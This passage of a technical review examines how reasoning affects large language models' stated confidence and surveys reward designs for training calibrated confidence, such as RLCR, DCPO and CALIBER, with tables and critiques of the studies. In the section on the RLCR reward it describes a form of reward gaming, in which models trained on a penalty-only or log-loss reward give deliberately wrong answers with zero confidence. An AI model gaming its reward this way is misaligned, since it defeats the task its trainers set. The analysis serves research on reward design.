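Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model explores alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. In their first test, they cut each chain off at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and collected the answer and stated confidence at each point. They used the two factual sets, where accuracy changes little along the chain. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models on nearly every measure, but showed no consistent trend in the ordinary models, whose Brier scores on NonambigQA were best at 0%.

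The second test changed the text of the chain. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, either removing phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe", or removing every detour and keeping only what supported the final answer. They also cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the altered chain and gave an answer and a confidence:

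| Chain | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72% and 73% with all four chains, so the changes in ECE come from changes in stated confidence. Removing the detours raised ECE the most, to about the level with no chain. Removing the passage about confidence had little effect on ECE. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on how the search for an answer went than on an explicit assessment of whether the answer is right.

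The test doesn't separate the effects of detours and phrases of doubt as cleanly as the table suggests. In the published example, the original chain lists several countries that might award the Order of the Elephant and contains phrases of doubt throughout. The version without detours is three short, confident paragraphs, so removing the detours also removed the doubt and most of the length. Removing only the phrases of doubt produced about half of the rise in ECE. The detours probably have some effect of their own, since removing them lowered AUROC, whereas removing only the phrases of doubt raised it. With only those phrases removed, the model almost always reported either 95% or 65% confidence on TriviaQA, and its answers at 95% were usually right.

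This result fits the experiments on the answer token, which showed that a model's final output depends on the text before it. A chain that supports one answer leads to high stated confidence, and a chain that records a difficult search leads to lower confidence. Stated confidence is better calibrated to the extent that difficult searches end in more errors.

In the third test, Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains as examples to imitate. ECE fell for all three models on both factual sets. For GLM-4, it fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. For the other two models, it fell by between 0.02 and 0.05. The effect therefore does not require special training. But the experiment had no control with three examples of ordinary, direct reasoning, so some of the gain may come from seeing worked examples of any kind.

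### Confidence changes less than difficulty

Even the better calibrated models lowered their confidence too little on harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy was 24 points lower on NonambigQA than on TriviaQA, but its average confidence fell by at most about eight points if it was overconfident throughout on NonambigQA. In that case, its average confidence there equaled its accuracy plus ECE, or 0.686. On TriviaQA, the same sum gives an upper limit of 0.769. The model rarely reported confidence below 55%.

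Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence on easy questions. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always reported 88% confidence would be overconfident by 28 points on a test where it scored 60%, and underconfident by 9 points on one where it scored 97%.

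Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 11 models, using a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence in the chosen answer was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, but underconfident on SciQ science questions and SAT reading questions. Reasoning models can be underconfident too. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the SAT questions right with an average confidence of 76%.

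Since these tests differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues also built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. The model learns that an American man or woman has reached a certain age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

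$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where S_i is the chance that the person survives to age i and q_i is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. A stated confidence can thus be compared with a true probability for every single answer, which is impossible with ordinary questions. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

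Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models. Their average accuracy was only slightly higher (54.2% against 52.8%, where the best possible guesses would score 56.8%), so accuracy explains little of the difference. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Chat models also rounded more, giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

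This comparison is less clear because several models had apparently memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no such signs and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

The division into reasoning and chat models is also doubtful. Michael and colleagues counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning models, but these models solved only 42% and 45% of the LSAT puzzles, not far above GPT-4o's 36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they counted as a chat model, solved 97%, the same as o3. Michael and colleagues asked the models to use no more than 100 words of reasoning on those puzzles. The Claude models probably followed this instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length before it began its reply.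 If so, long reasoning contributed little to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's good result on LifeEval.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison, because the company built both from the same base model:

| Question set | V3 accuracy | V3 confidence | V3 ECE | R1 accuracy | R1 confidence | R1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT puzzles | 34.9% | 63.8% | 0.32 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| LifeEval | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.12 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.03 |
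| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.9% | 92.9% | 0.10 | 84.5% | 95.6% | 0.11 |
| SAT reading | 94.8% | 72.9% | 0.24 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 0.10 |
| SciQ | 97.1% | 86.6% | 0.11 | 97.6% | 93.4% | 0.04 |

On the SAT and SciQ questions, the two models were about equally accurate, and R1 was better calibrated because it was more confident. On LifeEval, it was better calibrated because it was less confident. Reasoning training therefore raised R1's confidence on some questions and lowered it on others, although the factual questions that Yoon and colleagues used might suggest that it only lowers confidence. The true-or-false questions are the exception, and the 86 LSAT puzzles are too few for a precise ECE.

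### When high accuracy hides overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reached a less favourable conclusion after testing four commercial reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and often gave ratings above 85 even when they were wrong.

Calibration looked good on two older benchmarks and poor on three newer ones. The models got over 90% right on the older two, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They scored about 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA, and below 40% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. A model that always states high confidence will be nearly calibrated on an easy benchmark, so a low ECE there does not show that the model recognises its errors.

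Across the five benchmarks, ECE fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of almost exactly −1 for three of the models and −0.69 for Claude. Constant confidence above the model's accuracy would produce a correlation of exactly −1. So would confidence that fell nine points for every ten-point drop in accuracy, which would be much less misleading. The correlation measures how closely the results follow a line, not how steep the line is. Each correlation is also based on only five benchmarks.

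SimpleQA's question selection makes overconfidence more likely. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly at least once. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-4 will therefore score lower on SimpleQA than on other questions that seem equally familiar to it, and its confidence won't reflect that selection.

Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results show how overconfident those models were but not whether reasoning caused it. Their one outside comparison is with GPT-4 before its post-training, which was well calibrated on MMLU, but that calibration was measured from the probabilities of answer letters, not from stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues also found every reasoning model overconfident on NonambigQA, so the two teams hardly disagree about overconfidence.

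### Longer reasoning in the same model

The sharper disagreement is about how longer reasoning affects the same model's calibration. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. They state in their abstract that the models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but both accuracy and calibration improved when averaged over all benchmarks.

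The averages hide differences between benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about five points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose about twice as much. Little changed on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, presumably because longer reasoning can't recover an obscure fact the model never learned but can make its guess look better supported.

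The longer preprint, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also separately examines the questions that a model got wrong at every level. On these, ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two points for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. But a model whose confidence rose on every question would have a higher ECE on this subset and a lower ECE on the questions it always got right. The preprint doesn't separately analyze the questions that models always got right, so the result doesn't show that calibration got worse overall.

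In Yoon and colleagues' earlier test, calibration improved steadily up to the point where the model would normally stop reasoning. When they forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of the chain, calibration didn't reliably improve. Longer reasoning may therefore stop helping at about the chain's natural length, once the model has considered the alternatives it can generate.

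Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, concluded that larger reasoning budgets consistently impair calibration, but they used a different task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with its experts' confidence in them (low, medium, high or very high). The researchers had models predict the hidden labels of 300 statements, and called a model overconfident if it predicted higher labels than the experts gave.

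This measures how well a model knows what experts believe, not how confident it is in its own answer. A model might predict "high" for a statement that the experts labelled "medium" and also correctly report that its prediction has only a 45% chance of being right. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask for that probability and report no ECE, so their results are only indirect evidence about calibration in the usual sense.

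Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with reasoning budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with a budget of 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The initial rise was ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance. Average predicted confidence exceeded the experts' by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second set, which required predicting how strongly cancer researchers had classified substances as carcinogenic, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. The model did drift towards higher labels, but accuracy fell and then recovered, so "consistently" is too strong a word for the effect of longer reasoning.

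In the same paper, a reasoning model was less biased than an ordinary one, even though more reasoning made another model more biased. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated the experts' confidence by 0.066 on average, while the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, overestimated it by 0.283.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, with the label printed at the end of each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

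### A small study of calibration drift

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of how longer reasoning could cause overconfidence. In this theory, the first few tokens of a chain commit it to a hypothesis. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so it is more likely to support that hypothesis than to contradict it. The argument becomes more consistent and stated confidence rises, but the answer and its accuracy stay the same.

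The conclusion follows from the assumption that the model never changes its answer. Real models often do, as Min and colleagues found in reasoning chains that continued past a confident wrong answer. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their theory describes an idealised case.

Their experiment used 47 trick questions and an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts that asked for four amounts of reasoning. The confidence column here is the sum of the accuracy and the gap that they report:

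| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs can't be right. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, the ECE must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. Judging by the overall gaps, which are possible values, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning and least overconfident with heavy reasoning. Confidence hardly changed because it was already close to its maximum.

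The two researchers call their evidence preliminary. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and they note that a model may be more likely to give a usable response when it is more confident. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. The experiment therefore does not really support the idea that more reasoning makes calibration worse.

### Asking a model to review its reasoning

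A developer can have the model examine a finished chain of reasoning instead of extending it. Mei and colleagues gave the question, reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked it to state its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. One prompt was neutral, a second told the model to identify flaws in the reasoning, and a third did the same but withheld the original confidence.

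Averaged over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the neutral prompt raised ECE slightly and the two critical prompts lowered it, with the largest drops on SimpleQA. Telling a model to look for flaws probably lowers its confidence whether or not the answer is wrong, which would improve the calibration of any overconfident model on a hard test. Consistent with this, the third prompt slightly raised ECE on the easier StrategyQA. The team measured only calibration error, not AUROC, which would show whether the review also helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

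The models differed clearly, which the averages do not show. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less confident and better calibrated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the four, became more confident. The share of Claude's answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, according to the longer preprint. Mei and colleagues could only suggest that the cause lies in details of Claude that Anthropic has not published.

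One possible reason is that a finished argument is persuasive to read, especially if it no longer shows signs of a difficult search. Another is that models tend to trust answers they take to be their own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with chat models. Michael and colleagues gave models prepared answers, only 52% of them right, and presented them as the model's own earlier work. Claude Sonnet 4 reported an average confidence of 96%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version Mei and colleagues used, reported 60%, so this tendency alone doesn't explain why the review made it more confident.

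### Categories, numbers and the remaining conflict

The way of asking can change ECE more than reasoning does. In an additional test, Yoon and colleagues had the models report a bare probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing from ten categories. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, although its accuracy was almost the same. That rise is larger than the whole difference between R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct when both used categories. On NonambigQA the results were:

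| Model | ECE, categories | ECE, number | AUROC, categories | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 0.297 | 0.374 | 0.720 | 0.672 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.721 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.721 | 0.647 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.743 | 0.796 |

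When the models stated their confidence as numbers instead of categories, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE in two of these three pairs, and Qwen3 had nearly the same ECE with and without reasoning (0.380 and 0.379). On TriviaQA, the reasoning models kept a small advantage in ECE in all four pairs. Their advantage in AUROC held in all eight comparisons and was usually larger than with categories. So on factual questions, the finding that reasoning models rank their answers better is more robust than the finding that their stated probabilities are better calibrated. Tao and colleagues likewise found that reasoning mode improved the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence, but that its ECE fell because its accuracy rose.

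Mei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number, the format in which reasoning models look worst, and did not report AUROC, the measure on which these models do best. These choices explain much of why the two teams describe reasoning models so differently. They can't explain all of it, because Michael and colleagues also asked for numbers and found several reasoning models well calibrated or underconfident. On multiple-choice questions, however, Michael and colleagues had the models divide 100% among all the options, which may have discouraged very high values.

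The clearest improvement and the clearest deterioration both occurred on factual questions, so the kind of question doesn't resolve the conflict. Yoon and colleagues saw calibration improve along the chain on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where their models got between 45% and 82% right. Mei and colleagues saw it get worse with deeper reasoning on SimpleQA, where accuracy was below 40%. Considering alternatives may reveal a model's uncertainty between two answers when it has partial knowledge of them, whereas further text may only add support to a guess when it has no relevant knowledge. This would reconcile the results, but neither team tested it.

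The kind of prompt can't explain the deterioration on SimpleQA either, since Mei and colleagues used the same kind at every level of reasoning. Finding the cause would require varying one model's reasoning budget on factual questions of graded difficulty, asking for confidence both as a category and as a number, and measuring AUROC as well as ECE. It would also require newer models, since the most recent ones in these studies date from mid-2025 and the models of late 2026 may not be overconfident to the same degree.

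## Training reasoning models to be calibrated

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't score a reasoning model's stated confidence, which may partly explain why that confidence depends so much on how people ask for it. Since mid-2025, several teams have changed the reward so that it is higher when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply on questions like those used in training, but less reliably on new kinds of questions. The teams disagree about whether the change reduces accuracy.

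### Why the usual reward gives no reason to express doubt

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. The reward for "I don't know" is also 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, equal to its error rate, so it stated almost complete certainty on every question.

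### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

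$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

When an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right (p = 0.6), the expected reward is 0.36 for stating a confidence of 0.6, 0.35 for stating 0.5 and 0.20 for stating 1. The penalty (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating p always maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

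The reward needs both parts. With the squared penalty alone, a model that honestly reported its confidence would average −0.24 on the answer with a 60% chance of being correct, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

Log loss has a similar problem even with the correctness term, because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest model would earn −0.07 on the 60% answer, and an answer would need about a 65% chance of being right to score higher than a deliberate error. In a toy task with five options and very little evidence, the log-loss version gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the RLCR version was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA the log-loss version did not collapse, and it reached 59.5% accuracy,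 compared with 62.1% for RLCR. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also found that the two scores gave accuracies within one point of each other on two small Qwen3 models.

### How well RLCR worked

The main experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so that some questions were answerable only from memory. Another trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The comparison also included a second 7B model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. "New" tests in the table are averages over six other question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models:

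| Training set and method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
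| Mathematics, ordinary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on the kinds of question it was trained on. The classifier matched RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) in mathematics and ranked answers better, but it did worse on new kinds of question and requires running a second large model.

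The averages on new questions hide errors in both directions. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an accuracy of 12% on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions and 91% on CommonsenseQA, with ECEs of 0.34 and 0.30. If it was overconfident throughout on SimpleQA and underconfident throughout on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was 0.46 and 0.61, a difference of 15 points compared with 79 for accuracy. The ordinary model had a much lower ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.09), but only because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy.

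Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gain from RLCR varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 with the ordinary reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.36 and 0.23. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the squared penalty and also uses the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning process.

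### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Some users would accept a risky guess, while others would prefer no answer to a wrong one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, let the user set a threshold t, the lowest chance of being right at which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is

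$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4 points, so an answer with a 60% chance loses one point on average, and the model should decline.

The method failed when the researchers put the threshold in the prompt and varied it during training. The model declined about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero, where it should always answer.

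They then had the model answer and state a confidence q, and applied the threshold afterwards, withholding the answer if q was below t. For this version they rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q + (q - q^2) = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². This is exactly the RLCR reward. A model trained with it is therefore learning to serve users with every level of caution, and each user can choose a threshold later without retraining.

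Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems using PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a second network, called the critic, that predicts the reward from the text so far. Its prediction at the final token can itself serve as a confidence, with no extra text. The test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and the ECEs are a smoothed version of the usual measure:

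| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

Wu and colleagues write that the small model surpasses frontier models at quantifying uncertainty. Their main measure is how much abstention improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.802 for the small model, using the confidence it was trained to state, and 0.207 for GPT-5, or factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. But GPT-5 started from a much better ratio, and after abstention it still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the small model. The small model's higher AUROC is better evidence that its confidence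 distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, though GPT-5 had no training for this task.

On SimpleQA, the training lowered the small model's ECE from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. Its accuracy was only 5.8%, so an ECE of 0.459 implies that its average confidence was still around 50%. Wu and colleagues call the result comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.451, but Gemini got 54.5% of the questions right. The critic's prediction transferred worse, with an ECE of 0.665.

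### DCPO and the conflict between gradients

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a single combined reward makes accuracy and calibration pull against each other. (This is a different team from the one that tested token probabilities on mathematics questions.) In their argument, right runs tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right runs more common and so raises average confidence, whereas an overconfident model needs its average confidence to fall. They compare the two training directions with a weighted inner product:

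$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}},\, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \bigr\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar{\varphi}}\ \text{Cov}(R, \varphi) < 0$$

R is 1 for a correct run and 0 for an incorrect one, φ is the run's confidence, φ̄ is the average confidence, and ℓ is the calibration loss. The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident. When the product is negative, a step towards one goal moves the model away from the other.

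The proof has a gap. Suppose half the runs are right with a confidence of 0.95 and half are wrong with a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.40. If wrong runs become more common, at 60%, average confidence falls to 0.89, but accuracy falls to 0.40 and the gap widens to 0.49. Calibration improves only if the accuracy inside the loss stays fixed at 0.50. Ma and colleagues define the loss in terms of the current accuracy but omit that dependence when they take the gradient. With squared loss and the missing term restored, the product is

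$$2\,(\bar{\varphi} - \bar{R})\,\bigl(\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr) \ge 0$$

where R̄ is the accuracy. The covariance equals the variance of R multiplied by the difference in average confidence between right and wrong runs. That difference can't exceed 1, so for an overconfident model the two directions don't conflict.

Rewarding calibration conflicts with rewarding correctness when training compares each run's confidence with a fixed target, such as the share of correct runs in the group. With a target of 0.50, the correct runs in the example have a squared error of 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.12, so the calibration reward favours wrong runs. RLCR instead compares each run's confidence with that run's own outcome. The errors are then 0.0025 for correct runs and 0.72 for wrong ones, so the reward strongly favours correct runs.

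RLCR may have a different weakness on hard questions. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one, whereas under the ordinary reward the difference is always 1. When q is 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, which gives the model little incentive to solve questions on which it states low confidence. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels this effect if every run in the group states the same confidence, but Damani and colleagues left out that division.

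### How DCPO separates the two goals

Ma and colleagues call their method decoupled calibration policy optimization, or DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and the calibration reward only those after it. (Yaldiz and colleagues separated the answer token from the rest of the run in a similar way.) The calibration reward is

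$$R_c = -\,\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda\,\bar{R} + (1-\lambda)\,R\bigr)\bigr|$$

where R̄ is now the share of right answers among eight runs on the question, R is the outcome of this run and λ = 0.5. If six of the eight runs are right, the target is 0.875 for a right run and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's share makes the target less noisy, and the run's own outcome teaches the model to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

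This reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell the six right runs from the two wrong ones, its ideal confidence is 0.75. Squared error would be lowest at the average target, 0.75, but absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.875. Ma and colleagues support their method with a theorem that assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* offers some evidence that the choice of scoring rule matters. With Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics, the Brier score ranked answers better than a linear score, which penalises absolute error as this reward does.

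DCPO nevertheless worked well. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500 and four sets of competition problems:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average accuracy, five sets | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
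| GRPO, prompted for confidence | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was hardly better calibrated than RLCR, so its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO on average (51.5% compared with 51.4%) but better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.175 compared with GRPO's 0.287.

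### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In this experiment, how much accuracy RLCR lost depended on the baseline. RLCR was 3.9 points below GRPO when GRPO only had to solve the problem, but 0.9 points below when GRPO also had to state a confidence. Compared with the second baseline, RLCR was more accurate on the three easier sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, as one would expect if its reward gives too little incentive on hard questions. But the results for Qwen3-14B don't fit that explanation, since RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all five sets, by 4.5 points on average.

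Wu and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy with the same reward formula. Their model scored 75.5% on AIME 2024 and 62.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.5% and 60.8% for the ordinary reward. They used PPO instead of GRPO, and their model already solved most of these problems, so its confidence was probably high enough for the reward to favour correctness strongly. A combined reward can therefore improve calibration without reducing accuracy, as Damani and colleagues claim, but not in every set-up.

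Separate updates seem a sensible precaution, since DCPO's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 when Ma and colleagues removed the separation. RLCR also has no separation, but its ECE was much lower than 0.258, so the harm probably came from combining shared updates with DCPO's particular targets, which can conflict. Damani and colleagues also tried applying a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence, after ordinary training. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Training the two parts at the same time, as DCPO does, may therefore matter as much as separating them.

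### Confidence before and after reasoning

DCPO mixes two quantities in one number: how often the model solves a question and whether this particular answer is right. The team at Cohere Labs behind *CALIBER* had the model state them separately. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question x, so its confidence can only estimate how often its attempts would succeed. Afterwards it has also seen a chain of thought z and an answer y:

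$$q_{\text{before}} \approx P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad q_{\text{after}} \approx P(\text{right} \mid x, z, y)$$

If six of eight runs are correct, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in every run. The target for the second is 1 in the six correct runs and 0 in the other two. Both confidence rewards use squared error, and the team added them to the usual correctness reward rather than applying them in separate updates.

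The first confidence was hard to train because GRPO learns from differences between runs on the same question, and the target for that confidence is the same in every run. The model soon stated nearly the same number each time, so the team trained the first confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7B model and the first 100 of 500 in a 30B model.

They compared the method with simplified versions of earlier ones under a single training protocol. "DCPO-lite" keeps DCPO's mixed target but uses squared error and shared updates. All methods trained on mathematics, and for CALIBER the results concern the second confidence:

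| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, GPQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary reward | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, DCPO-lite | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
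| 30B, ordinary reward | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
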